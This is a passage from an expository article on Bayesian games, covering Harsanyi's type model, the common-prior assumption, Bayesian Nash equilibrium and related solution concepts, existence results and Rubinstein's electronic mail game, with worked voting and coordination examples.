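# Bayesian games and weakly dominated strategies in equilibrium selection

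## Games in which players hold private information

A Bayesian game is a mathematical model of strategic choice in which each player privately learns something before acting and holds probabilistic beliefs about what the others have learned. Economists use these games to study auctions, bargaining, voting and contracts. A bidder for a painting, for instance, knows what it is worth to her but can only guess what it is worth to the other bidders. Bayesian games often have several equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour that no player has a reason to depart from alone, and their outcomes can differ greatly. Some equilibria rest on weakly dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. Ruling out those equilibria seems natural, and it matters in practice because the designer of an auction or a vote can often guarantee more about the result if participants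 avoid such strategies.

In ordinary game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A strategy is a player's complete plan. When everyone moves once and simultaneously, a strategy is an action or a lottery over actions. Payoffs are measured in utility, a number that reflects how much a player wants an outcome. Game theorists assume that players maximise their expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could raise their expected utility by switching while the others keep their strategies. When two drivers meet on a narrow lane, both keeping left is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both keeping right.

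### The regress of beliefs

The analysis so far assumes complete information, meaning that every player knows the rules of the game, including the other players' payoffs. Until the 1960s, game theory dealt almost entirely with such games. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, the economist John Harsanyi (1967) considered this a major deficiency, since people in economic, political and military conflicts often lack that knowledge. Theorists already knew how to analyze games of imperfect information, in which a player knows the rules but has not seen some earlier move, such as the deal of the cards in poker. Games of incomplete information, in which players do not fully know the rules, seemed much harder to analyze.

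When two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs, firm 1's best price depends on what it expects firm 2's costs to be. Harsanyi called this a first-order expectation. But firm 2's price also depends on what it expects firm 1's costs to be, so firm 1 needs a second-order expectation about firm 2's first-order one. It then needs a third-order expectation about what firm 2 thinks firm 1 thinks firm 2's costs are, and so on without end. If each first-order expectation is a probability distribution, a second-order expectation is a distribution over distributions, and each higher order adds another layer. In a game with n players, each player has to form n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order ones, or 9 and 81 in a ten-player game.

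Harsanyi thought this regress was the basic reason for the theory's slow progress. He accepted that the mathematics of such sequences could be made rigorous, but thought any model that used them directly would be hopelessly cumbersome.

### A lottery over types

Harsanyi turned incomplete information into imperfect information. In his model, a lottery held before play begins settles everything the players might not know. Game theorists call this lottery a move by "nature". For the two firms, Harsanyi imagined four chance events: two fix the firms' costs and financial resources, and two fix how much each firm finds out about the other. Each firm observes its own costs and information but not its rival's, and both know the lottery's probabilities. Both firms therefore know the rules of the game and, like poker players, are ignorant only of how a chance move came out.

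Harsanyi used a lottery over payoffs to represent every kind of ignorance that players may have. They may not know what physical results their actions will have, what the other players want, or which actions the others have available. Even uncertainty about available actions can be treated as uncertainty about payoffs. An action that a player cannot take is equivalent, for the analysis, to one that the player could take but that would always bring a disastrous payoff.

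In modern notation the resulting Bayesian game is a tuple

G = (N, A₁, …, Aₙ, T₁, …, Tₙ, u₁, …, uₙ, p).

Here N is the set of players 1 to n, Aᵢ is the set of actions open to player i, and Tᵢ is the set of player i's possible types. The function uᵢ assigns player i a payoff for every combination of actions and types. The prior p assigns a probability to every profile of types t = (t₁, …, tₙ). Nature first draws t from p, then each player i learns only tᵢ, and then all players act at the same time.

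A strategy in this game is a function σᵢ from Tᵢ to Aᵢ, so a player with k types needs a list of k actions, one for each type. She knows her own type, but her strategy must also cover the types she is not, because the other players don't know her type and their best responses depend on what each of her possible types would do.

Beliefs follow from p by Bayes' rule. Write t₋ᵢ for the types of everyone except i. A player of type tᵢ assigns to t₋ᵢ the probability

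p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) = p(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) / p(tᵢ),

where p(tᵢ), the overall probability of type tᵢ, is the sum of p(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) over every profile s₋ᵢ that the others could have. Suppose each firm has either low or high costs, with probability 0.4 that both are low, 0.4 that both are high, and 0.1 for each of the two mixed cases. A low-cost firm then believes that its rival has low costs with probability 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. A high-cost firm puts that probability at 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. A firm's own type is evidence about its rival's.

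In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II* (1968), Harsanyi proved that every Nash equilibrium of the lottery game yields an equilibrium of the original game with incomplete information, and conversely. The standard tools for analyzing Nash equilibria therefore also apply to the original game.

One can also picture each player in this model as a person picked at random from a population of people with different attributes. Reinhard Selten suggested another version to Harsanyi, in which every type is a separate player. All of them choose actions, and a lottery then selects one type for each role to be active. If player i has kᵢ types, the game has k₁ + … + kₙ players instead of n. This version makes it clear that each type chooses for itself, with its own beliefs and interests.

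### Three voters

*Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information* (Palfrey and Srivastava, 1989) gives an example in which three voters choose between two options, a and b, by majority. Each voter independently prefers b with probability 0.8 and a with probability 0.2. A voter gets utility 1 if their preferred option wins and 0 otherwise.

In the tuple, N is {1, 2, 3}, each voter's actions are "vote a" and "vote b", and each voter has two types, tₐ (prefers a) and t_b (prefers b). Because the draws are independent, p is the product of the individual probabilities. For example, voter 1 prefers a and the others prefer b with probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128. All three prefer b with probability 0.512, exactly two do with probability 0.384, exactly one does with probability 0.096, and none do with probability 0.008.

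Because types are independent, a voter also learns nothing about the others from her own type, unlike the firms above. Whatever she prefers, she assigns probability 0.64 to both of the others preferring b, 0.32 to their being split, and 0.04 to both preferring a. Palfrey and Srivastava let the probability of preferring b be any q for which q² exceeds one half, so that every voter thinks it more likely than not that the other two both prefer b.

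A strategy specifies one vote for each of the two types, so there are four strategies without randomisation: voting for the preferred option, always voting for a, always voting for b, and voting against one's preference.

### What a type stands for

For these voters a type is simply a preference, but in general it covers everything a player privately knows that matters to the game, including information and beliefs about others. Harsanyi built each type from two components: what the player knows about payoffs, and what the player believes, including beliefs about other players' beliefs. Two types of the same firm could therefore have identical costs and differ only in how well informed they think their rival is.

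The regress of beliefs about beliefs is still implicit in the model, and anyone can recover it. In the example of the firms with correlated costs, a low-cost firm 1 believes with probability 0.8 that firm 2 has low costs, which is its first-order belief. A low-cost firm 2 would assign probability 0.8 to firm 1 having low costs, and a high-cost firm 2 would assign 0.2. The low-cost firm 1 therefore also holds a second-order belief: with probability 0.8, firm 2 is 80 per cent confident that firm 1 has low costs, and with probability 0.2 it is only 20 per cent confident. The third-order belief and the infinitely many after it follow in the same way from the four numbers in the prior.

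The harder matter is the converse. Somebody could start with an arbitrary infinite hierarchy of beliefs and ask whether any Harsanyi type corresponds to it. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that one does, under mild conditions. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Games* set out the levels for two players. Let Θ be the set of payoff-relevant facts, such as the possible costs, and let Δ(X) be the set of probability distributions over a set X. Then define

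X₀ = Θ, X₁ = X₀ × Δ(X₀), and in general Xₙ = Xₙ₋₁ × Δ(Xₙ₋₁).

A first-order belief is a distribution over X₀, the set of possible facts. A second-order belief is a distribution over X₁, which pairs the facts with the other player's first-order belief. Higher-order beliefs follow the same pattern, and a hierarchy consists of one belief from each level.

The main condition is coherence. If a player's first-order belief puts 30 per cent on low costs, her second-order belief, which also covers costs, must do the same. Each player must also assume that the others are coherent, that the others assume this too, and so on. Then a player's infinite sequence of beliefs is equivalent to a single probability distribution over the facts and the other player's hierarchy of beliefs. A Harsanyi type has the same kind of belief, about the facts and other players' types. The set of all such hierarchies is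 the universal type space, and it shows that Harsanyi's shortcut loses no generality as a description of what people believe.

Games with private information can become intractable. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*, point out that a model rich enough to represent a given set of belief hierarchies may need infinitely many states. An equilibrium may then not exist, though neither problem arises with three voters who have two types each. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) recalls a game by Friedenberg and Meier that has finitely many actions but no equilibrium on the universal type space. The paper also shows that an equilibrium exists in a wide class of games if there is a single product probability measure such that no player assigns positive probability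 to any event that has probability zero under it.

### One prior for everyone

Harsanyi used a single probability distribution p over all players' types. This is the common-prior assumption, under which each player's beliefs come from conditioning p on their own type. Mertens and Zamir's construction does not require it. Harsanyi called games that satisfy the assumption consistent and the rest inconsistent. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968), he showed that a common prior is essentially unique where it exists, and he recommended using consistent models unless there were special reasons against them.

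An example by the economist Faruk Gul, which Bonanno and Nehring discuss, shows that ordinary-looking beliefs can be inconsistent with a common prior. Ann knows whether it is raining. Bob does not, and assigns rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5. Ann considers these two values equally likely whether or not it is raining. All of this is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Suppose these beliefs came from a common prior. Ann's beliefs imply that, under this prior, Bob's probability is statistically independent of the weather, so rain must be equally likely whether his probability is 0.4 or 0.5. But Bob's beliefs imply that, under the same prior, the probability of rain is 0.4 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so no common prior exists.

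Robert Aumann made the main argument for the common prior assumption in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). He argued that people with different information may reasonably hold different probabilities, but people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for doing so. Differences in belief must then come from differences in information, which is what a common prior expresses. Aumann also defended economists' practice of letting each person have their own utilities but not their own probabilities. He argued that tastes are inherently personal, whereas a probability can be biased, and one may sensibly ask an expert for a better one.

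Aumann also made a practical argument for common priors. He described a two-person zero-sum game in which sound play gives the first player exactly 1, then constructed an equilibrium with different priors in which both players expect to win 3. The players stake 9 on whether their choices match, and each assigns probability 2/3 to winning, so each expects 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3. A theory that permits such equilibria rules out very little, which is a good reason to want common priors but not evidence that people have them.

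In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people share a prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Many people seem to violate this consequence of the common prior assumption daily. For example, two pundits who give different odds on an election, when those odds are common knowledge between them, cannot both be Bayesians with a common prior.

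The deepest objection concerns what the prior represents. There was never a time when a voter who prefers a did not know her own tastes. Harsanyi conceded that his model seems to have players existing, however briefly, before they learn their own attributes, and he called this unrealistic. Gul's *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998) argues that if types are a way of writing down hierarchies of beliefs, then all the states except the actual one are notation, and a "prior" over the states describes nobody's beliefs at any time. In Gul's view, taking the prior stage literally does not save the argument, because that reading is not Bayesian and the common prior remains problematic.

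Bonanno and Nehring accept much of this but still find a meaning for the assumption. They prove that, for two people, a weak form of the common prior is equivalent to the absence of any "agreement to disagree", whether about the probability of an event or any other aspect of their beliefs. Ann and Bob do agree to disagree, so they lack a common prior even in this weak form. Suppose that, if it rains, an asset pays 0 when Bob's number is 0.4 and 0.22 when it is 0.5. If it is dry, the asset pays 0.20 when his number is 0.4 and 0.02 when it is 0.5. Ann expects it to pay 0.11 whatever she knows about the weather, and Bob expects 0.12 whichever number he holds. If Bob buys the asset from Ann at 0.115, both expect to profit, and each knows that the other does. The condition refers only to beliefs that people actually hold, so it needs no imaginary earlier stage. A stronger form of the common prior,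 which results such as Aumann's require, also rules out mistaken beliefs and any suspicion of them. Bonanno and Nehring extend the mathematics to three or more people, but they are unsure whether the condition they use there has an equally natural interpretation.

This seems to answer the charge that the common prior assumption is meaningless, but it does not explain why anyone should expect the assumption to be true. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, reopened Aumann's question about personal probabilities, and Robin Hanson (2006) counts Morris among those whom Aumann's reasoning did not convince. Hanson gives a different argument, that Bayesians who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. The assumption looks safest where the lottery has a real counterpart. If the three voters come from a large electorate in which a trusted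 poll has found 80 per cent support for b, it is easy to see why they would all start from 0.8. Without such a poll, giving three strangers the same prior is a modelling convenience.

### Stages, values and mechanisms

Harsanyi's lottery divides the game into three stages. Ex ante, nobody knows any type. At the interim stage each player knows only their own. Ex post, all types are known. The same arrangement can look quite different at each stage. Suppose that the three voters always get whichever option most of them prefer. Ex post, each voter has a utility of 1 or 0. At the interim stage, a voter who prefers a gets her way unless both of the others prefer b, so her expected utility is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, while a voter who prefers b expects 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. Ex ante, a voter expects 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.84. Players in a Bayesian game choose at the interim stage. Given everyone's strategies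 σ, type tᵢ evaluates its prospects as

Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(σ(t), t),

with the sum running over all the type profiles t₋ᵢ that the others might have.

The voters have private values, meaning that each voter's preferences depend only on her own type. If voter 1 learned that the other two preferred b, she might change her forecast of the result, but not her opinion of which result is better. With interdependent values, a player's preferences also depend on other players' types. Palfrey and Srivastava, who use the term "common values", give the example of auctions of oil leases. Each bidder has a private estimate of how much oil lies under the tract, and would revise her estimate of the lease's worth if she saw her rivals' estimates. They note that most applications up to 1989 assumed private values, an assumption they call "clearly quite restrictive".

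In mechanism design, a principal chooses the rules of the game, and the agents are the players with private information. The principal might be a government that sells oil leases or a committee that drafts a voting procedure. A mechanism consists of a set of messages Mᵢ for each agent i and a function g that turns the messages sent into an outcome. Together with the agents' types, payoffs and prior, it forms a Bayesian game in which the actions are messages.

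The principal wants an allocation rule, a function x that assigns an outcome to each profile of types. A set-valued rule assigns several acceptable outcomes to a profile, and the principal is indifferent among them. The simplest way to try to implement a rule is a direct mechanism, in which each agent reports their type and the principal applies x to the reports. The rule is incentive compatible if reporting the truth is a best response for every type of every agent when everyone else reports the truth.

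Suppose the principal wants the option that most of the three voters prefer. An ordinary ballot is then a direct mechanism, since naming an option amounts to reporting a type. The principal counts the ballots but does not observe the voters' preferences, so whether the majority's favourite wins depends on the voters' strategies.

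## Bayesian Nash equilibrium and the solution concepts close to it

A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, such that every type's action is a best response, given that type's beliefs and the others' strategies. The definition treats each player as if she knew the others' strategies, so she is uncertain only about which types she faces. Write Vᵢ(aᵢ, tᵢ) for the interim expected utility of type tᵢ if she takes action aᵢ while the others follow σ₋ᵢ. The strategies σ are an equilibrium if, for every player i, every type tᵢ and every alternative action aᵢ′,

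Vᵢ(σᵢ(tᵢ), tᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(aᵢ′, tᵢ).

This is the interim definition, since each type chooses after learning who she is. The ex ante definition is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player picks a whole strategy before nature draws the types. Player i then compares strategies by her average utility over all her possible types,

Uᵢ(σ) = Σ p(tᵢ) · Vᵢ(σᵢ(tᵢ), tᵢ),

and in equilibrium she cannot raise this average by switching.

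The two definitions agree when every type has positive probability. A strategy lists a separate action for each type, so a player can change one entry without changing the others. If some type could gain by acting differently, changing its entry would raise Uᵢ by the gain multiplied by p(tᵢ), which is positive. If no type can gain, no term of the sum can rise, so Uᵢ can't rise either.

A type with probability zero adds nothing to Uᵢ, so the ex ante definition allows her any action. The interim definition still requires a best response from her, although Bayes' rule does not determine her beliefs, because it would require dividing by zero. The difference hardly matters for two-type voters, but it matters a good deal when types form a continuum and each type has probability zero.

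### The equilibria of the three-voter game

Suppose the other two voters vote for what they prefer. A voter who prefers a then gets 0.36 by voting a, but only 0.04 by voting b, since a would need both other votes. A voter who prefers b gets 0.96 by voting b and 0.64 by voting a. Truthful voting is therefore an equilibrium by the interim definition.

The ex ante calculation gives the same answer. When the other two voters are truthful, voting truthfully has an expected payoff of 0.84, compared with 0.776 for always voting b, 0.584 for always voting a, and 0.52 for voting against one's preference.

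But everyone always voting b is also an equilibrium. Each voter faces two certain votes for b, so her own vote can't change the outcome and she has no reason to switch. A voter who prefers a gets 0 however she votes. The majority gets its worse outcome whenever at least two voters prefer a, which happens with probability 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104. Everyone always voting a is an equilibrium for the same reason, and the majority then gets its worse outcome with probability 0.896.

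There are no other equilibria, even if voters randomise. A vote matters only when the other two voters split. If they split with positive probability, both types of the remaining voter do strictly better by voting truthfully. So a voter can vote untruthfully in equilibrium only if the other two never split. Because the voters' types and any randomisation are independent, this requires the other two to always vote for the same option, whatever their types. They are then untruthful as well, and applying the same argument to each of them shows that all three must always vote for that option.

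A voter's ex ante expected payoff is 0.84 in the truthful equilibrium, 0.80 if everyone votes b, and 0.20 if everyone votes a. At the interim stage, when each voter knows her own preference, voters disagree about which of the first two equilibria is better. A voter who prefers b expects 0.96 under truthful voting and gets 1 for certain when everyone votes b, while a voter who prefers a expects 0.36 under truthful voting and gets 0 when everyone votes b.

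### Concepts that demand more

Bayesian Nash equilibrium makes the strong assumption that players know the prior and correctly anticipate what every type of every other player would do. Other solution concepts change these requirements, and some of them give a different result for the vote.

A dominant-strategy equilibrium requires the least knowledge from players. Each type's action must be at least as good as any alternative whatever the others do and whatever their types are, so a player needs to know only her own type. Truthful voting is such an equilibrium, because voting for one's favourite can never cause it to lose and makes it win when the others split. Always voting b is not, because a voter who prefers a would do better by voting a if the others split.

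In an ex post equilibrium, each type's action is a best response to the others' strategies for every possible profile of types. Players still need to know one another's strategies, but they don't need to know the prior, since nobody would want to change her action even after learning everyone's type. Every dominant-strategy equilibrium is an ex post equilibrium, and every ex post equilibrium is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium for any prior. Ex post equilibrium is a weaker requirement than dominant-strategy equilibrium, as in the vote, where everyone voting b is an ex post equilibrium because no voter regrets her ballot, whatever the others prefer.

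Many Bayesian Nash equilibria are not ex post equilibria. One example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. If there are two bidders, whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 100, it is an equilibrium for each to bid half her value. A bidder with a value of 80 then bids 40, which is the best she can do with the information she has. But if her rival turns out to have a value of 20, and so bid 10, she will wish she had bid 11.

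Perfect Bayesian equilibrium applies to games in which players move in turn. It specifies a strategy for each player and a belief at every point where a player has to choose. Each choice must be optimal given the belief at that point, and beliefs must follow from Bayes' rule at every point that the strategies reach with positive probability. Every perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, but some Bayesian Nash equilibria depend on suboptimal choices at points that no player expects to reach.

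Suppose the three voters vote openly, one after another. It is still a Bayesian Nash equilibrium for everyone to vote b regardless of the earlier votes. In this equilibrium, the third voter plans to vote b if the first two split, even if she prefers a. The plan doesn't lower her payoff because the split never occurs. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules the plan out, because it requires the third voter to vote for her favourite after a split. Each earlier voter then does strictly better by voting for her own favourite, since this keeps it possible for that option to win. The majority's favourite therefore wins in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium. With simultaneous secret ballots, voters have no unexpected moves to respond to, so perfect Bayesian equilibrium doesn't rule out any Bayesian Nash equilibrium, including the one in which everyone votes b.

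Even in sequential games, perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows players to hold implausible beliefs after an unexpected move. For example, a stranger who is a friend with probability 0.99 and an enemy with probability 0.01 may offer a gift. The stranger gets 1 if the recipient accepts the gift, −1 if she refuses it and 0 for offering nothing. The recipient gains 1 from accepting a friend's gift and loses 1 from accepting an enemy's. In one perfect Bayesian equilibrium, nobody offers a gift because the recipient would believe that anyone who did was an enemy, and would refuse. Bayes' rule does not exclude this belief, because a gift has zero probability in that equilibrium.

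### Concepts that demand less

An outside analyst may know the game but not everything the players have learned. Perhaps the voters have seen a poll, or talked to each other. Bayes correlated equilibrium, which Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris introduced, covers all such possibilities at once. Imagine a mediator who knows every player's type and privately recommends an action to each. Let r(a | t) be the probability that the mediator recommends the action profile a when the types are t. The rule r is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if every type wants to follow every recommendation she might receive, so that for all tᵢ, aᵢ and aᵢ′,

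Σ p(t) · r(a | t) · uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, t) ≥ Σ p(t) · r(a | t) · uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, t),

where both sums run over the others' types and recommended actions. If payoffs also depend on facts that no player's type reveals, the mediator knows those too.

No real mediator is necessary. Bergemann and Morris (2017), in *Belief-free rationalizability and informational robustness*, restate their earlier result that these rules are exactly those that can arise in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium when players may observe extra signals, provided that the original game and the signals have a common prior. These rules include every Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the original game, because the extra signals may be uninformative.

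In the three-voter game this freedom is very large. Suppose the mediator learns which option most voters dislike and tells all three to vote for it. Each voter knows the other two have received the same advice, so her vote can't change the result and she is no worse off complying. The majority then loses with certainty, which is worse than anything the ordinary equilibria allow.

Interim correlated rationalizability drops the assumption that players correctly anticipate each other's strategies. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007), in *Interim correlated rationalizability*, define it by repeated deletion. The procedure starts with all actions for all types. Each round keeps an action for a type only if it is a best response to some forecast about the others' types, their actions and the payoff-relevant facts. The forecast must agree with that type's beliefs about types and facts, and it may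 give positive probability only to actions that have survived so far for the types taking them. The rationalizable actions are those that survive every round.

Dekel and colleagues prove that these are the actions consistent with common certainty of rationality and of the beliefs in the model. That is, everyone is sure that everyone maximises expected utility, sure that everyone is sure of it, and so on. Any action that a type takes in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium is rationalizable, but the reverse often fails. For the three voters, neither vote is deleted for either type, because each vote is a best response if the voter expects the other two to vote alike.

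Their betting example shows how permissive the concept can be. Two players consider two states equally likely and have no further information. If both bet, one pays the other 3 units, and the state determines who pays. Betting also costs a player 1 unit, whether or not the other player bets. Player 1 may forecast that player 2 bets only in the state where player 1 wins. Betting then yields 2 half of the time and −1 the other half, for an average of 0.5. Player 2 may likewise forecast that player 1 bets only in the state where player 2 wins, so betting is rationalizable for both. Yet nobody bets in any Bayes correlated equilibrium, because any bet makes the players' combined payoff negative. Under a common prior, at least one player would therefore expect a loss, and she could get 0 by not betting.

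Rationalizability therefore allows some behaviour that Bayes correlated equilibrium excludes, but it also excludes some behaviour that Bayes correlated equilibrium allows. For someone who thinks the probability of rain is 0.7 and wants an umbrella only if it rains, the only rationalizable action is to take one. In a Bayes correlated equilibrium, she might receive a better forecast and leave it at home. Bergemann and Morris trace the difference to two assumptions. Rationalizability permits only extra signals that carry no news about payoffs, while Bayes correlated equilibrium also permits informative ones. Bayes correlated equilibrium imposes a common prior, while rationalizability lets players disagree about how the signals arise.

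One advantage of rationalizability over Bayesian Nash equilibrium is that a type's rationalizable actions depend only on her hierarchy of beliefs about the payoff-relevant facts, as Dekel and colleagues prove. Equilibrium actions can depend on more than these beliefs. In another of their examples, there are two equally likely states, and player 2 is indifferent among all outcomes. Player 1 chooses between a safe action worth 0.6 and a risky one worth 1 if player 2's choice of left or right matches the state, and 0 otherwise. If each player has a single type, player 2's choice cannot vary with the state, so the risky action is worth 0.5 in expectation and player 1 plays safe in every equilibrium.

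Each player now has two types, correlated with the state and with each other, but every type still considers the states equally likely. With Dekel and colleagues' numbers, there is an equilibrium in which one type of player 2 goes left and the other goes right. One type of player 1 then expects a match with probability 2/3, so she takes the risky action. The players' beliefs about the state, and their beliefs about those beliefs, are the same as before. A modeller who leaves out such extra types because they look redundant can lose equilibria without noticing.

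### When an equilibrium exists

A Bayesian game with finitely many players, types and actions always has an equilibrium if players may randomise. The proof uses Selten's version of the game, in which every type is a separate player. The three-voter game becomes an ordinary game with six players and two actions each, and John Nash's theorem of 1950 applies. In outline, each profile of randomised strategies determines a set of best responses for every player. These sets are never empty, any mixture of two best responses is a best response, and a limit of best responses is a best response to the limit of the others' strategies. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some profile is a best response to itself.

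With a continuum of types there are infinitely many such players, and the proof needs further assumptions. Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber's existence theorem of 1985 requires payoffs that vary continuously with actions, which is automatic if there are finitely many actions. It also requires what He, Sun and Xu (2026), in *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection*, call the absolute continuity condition on types. Under this condition, any set of type profiles that would have probability zero if each player's type were drawn independently from its own distribution must also have probability zero under the true prior. Independent types satisfy the condition, as do types with a joint probability density. It fails if two players' types are uniform between 0 and 1 and always equal, because independent draws would be equal with probability zero.

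A reformulation in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* helps explain why the condition matters. Suppose the two firms' costs are both low with probability 0.4 and both high with probability 0.4. We can treat the costs as independent, giving each of the four combinations probability 0.25, and keep expected utilities the same by multiplying payoffs by 1.6 when the costs match and by 0.4 when they differ. Absolute continuity guarantees that suitable multipliers also exist for a continuum of types. A player's expected utility then depends on a rival's strategy only through weighted averages of the rival's behaviour over many types. These averages change smoothly, so a fixed-point argument works again. If types drawn from a continuum are always equal, no finite multiplier can make this correction.

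The assumption of continuous payoffs is restrictive in auctions because, as He and colleagues note, a bidder's payoff jumps when her bid passes the highest rival bid. Theorists have to prove separately that such games have an equilibrium, or limit bids to a finite list.

Without absolute continuity, equilibrium can fail even with finitely many actions. Robert Simon showed this in 2003 with a three-player game that has equilibria, but none in measurable strategies, which are strategies regular enough to assign probabilities to the actions they produce. *A Measure Theoretic Paradox from a continuous colouring rule* (2022) connects such games with colouring problems. In a simple problem of this kind, a circle is rotated by an irrational fraction of a full turn, and every point must be coloured red or blue so that it differs in colour from the point it moves to. Each point belongs to an endless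 chain, and alternating colours works on any one chain. But in a measurable colouring, the red points would have to make up half the circle and stay red after two rotations. Any measurable set that two such rotations leave unchanged has length zero or the length of the whole circle, so no measurable colouring exists.

In Simon's game, the players' beliefs similarly link their types into separate families. *Bayesian games with nested information* (2024) explains that each family can have its own equilibrium while the combination of all these equilibria is not measurable.

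In 2014, Ziv Hellman found a two-player game that has no approximate interim equilibria in measurable strategies. For a small enough ε, some type of some player can always gain more than ε by deviating. Simon and Tomkowicz (2017) point out in *A Bayesian Game without ε-equilibria* that Hellman's game does have approximate ex ante equilibria for every positive ε, because large gains for a few types can be small on average. Simon later constructed games with three players and with two players that have no approximate equilibrium of either kind. These examples limit what one can prove about Bayesian games in general, but they don't apply to a ballot or an auction with finitely many types and bids, where the usual difficulty is having too many equilibria.

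### The electronic mail game

Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 electronic mail game shows how much equilibrium can depend on high-order beliefs about beliefs. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, Lizzi and Joanna want to dine together at whichever branch of a restaurant their favourite chef is working in that day. The chef is at branch A with probability 0.51 and at branch B with probability 0.49. Each gets 2 if they meet where he is and 0 if they meet at the other branch. Going to A alone is also worth 0, but going to B alone is worth −4 because of the parking.

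Only Lizzi finds out where the chef is. If she and the other player cannot communicate, both can go to A every time, for an expected payoff of 1.02 each. If the chef's location were common knowledge, they could go wherever he was and get 2 each.

Suppose instead that Lizzi's computer sends Joanna a message whenever the chef is at B. Joanna's computer automatically confirms it, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on, until a message fails to arrive. Each message fails with probability 0.01, so an exchange lasts 100 messages on average. Each woman sees how many messages her own computer has sent, and that number is her type.

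Suppose Lizzi goes to A whenever she learns that the chef is there. If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, it has received nothing, so either the chef is at A, or he is at B and the first message failed. The probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049, so Joanna is 99 per cent sure that he is at A. She goes to A, because that is worth at least 1.98 to her and going to B is worth at most −3.94.

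If Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no reply, she knows that the chef is at B. Either her message failed, which has probability 0.01, or it arrived and the reply failed, which has probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The first explanation is slightly more likely, at 0.01 / 0.0199 = 0.5025. If her message failed, Joanna has received nothing and goes to A. Even if Joanna goes to B whenever the message arrives, Lizzi's expected payoff from going to B is 2 × 0.4975 − 4 × 0.5025 = −1.015, so she goes to A and gets 0.

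If Joanna's computer has sent one message, she is in the same position. She knows that the chef is at B, but her reply is slightly more likely than not to have failed, in which case Lizzi is the type who goes to A. So Joanna goes to A as well, and the same reasoning extends to any number of messages. After 17 messages each, both women know where the chef is, both know that the other knows, and so on through many levels, but they still go to the wrong branch, as they would have if they had never communicated.

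Going to B is worth the risk only to someone who thinks the other will be there with probability at least 2/3, since 2 × 2/3 − 4 × 1/3 = 0. The confirmations keep that probability below one half. The women could do much better if Lizzi sent a single message and the computers never replied. There is then an equilibrium in which Lizzi goes to B whenever the chef is there, and Joanna goes to B if the message arrives. When Lizzi goes, she is 99 per cent sure that Joanna will be there too. Lizzi's expected utility over both states is about 1.97 and Joanna's is about 1.99, even though they share fewer levels of knowledge than after a long exchange.

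Bergemann and Morris give a general condition for a closely related game. Two players decide whether to make an investment that costs c and returns x, which is more than c, if both invest and the state is good. Otherwise it returns nothing. Investing is rationalizable for a player only if she assigns probability at least c/x to the state being good, at least c/x to the state being good and the other player also assigning that probability to it, and so on at every level. This condition is weaker than common knowledge that the state is good. With a cost of 4 and a return of 6, the payoffs match those from going to B when the chef is there, and the threshold is 2/3. If the e-mail messages are the only source of information, every type fails the condition at some level, however many messages she has seen.

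*Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (2026) extends the same reasoning from pairs of correspondents to networks and uses it to prove an impossibility result for coordination. Distance along a path through the network takes the place of the number of messages.

Rubinstein himself thought the result contradicted what one would expect people to do after 17 messages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson showed that long exchanges do not occur if sending a message reduces the sender's payoff, and that players do not attend to them if doing so reduces their own. Harvey Lederman blames the assumption that the players' rationality is common knowledge. If one player thinks it likely enough that the other would go to B even at a loss, they can coordinate there after finitely many messages. This makes the predicted behaviour more reasonable,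 but only by changing what the players believe about each other, so the prediction remains just as sensitive to those beliefs.

The induction depends on Lizzi going to A when she learns that the chef is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* calls this her unique best response, which is true only if Joanna might go to A. If Joanna is certain to go to B, Lizzi gets 0 at either branch. So there is another equilibrium in which both women always go to B, and each gets 0.98. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) includes a similar proviso in its version with a continuum of players, where the safe equilibrium is the only one in which everybody who has seen no signal plays safe. In the equilibrium where both women always go to B, Lizzi goes there even when she knows that the chef is at A. Going to A instead could never leave her worse off, and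 would leave her better off by 6 if Joanna went there too.

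## Weakly dominated strategies when players have types

If Lizzi knows that the chef is at branch A, going to B is a weakly dominated choice. In a game without types, an action aᵢ′ weakly dominates an action aᵢ if

uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

for every combination a₋ᵢ of the other players' actions, with strict inequality for at least one of them. It strictly dominates aᵢ if the inequality is strict for all of them.

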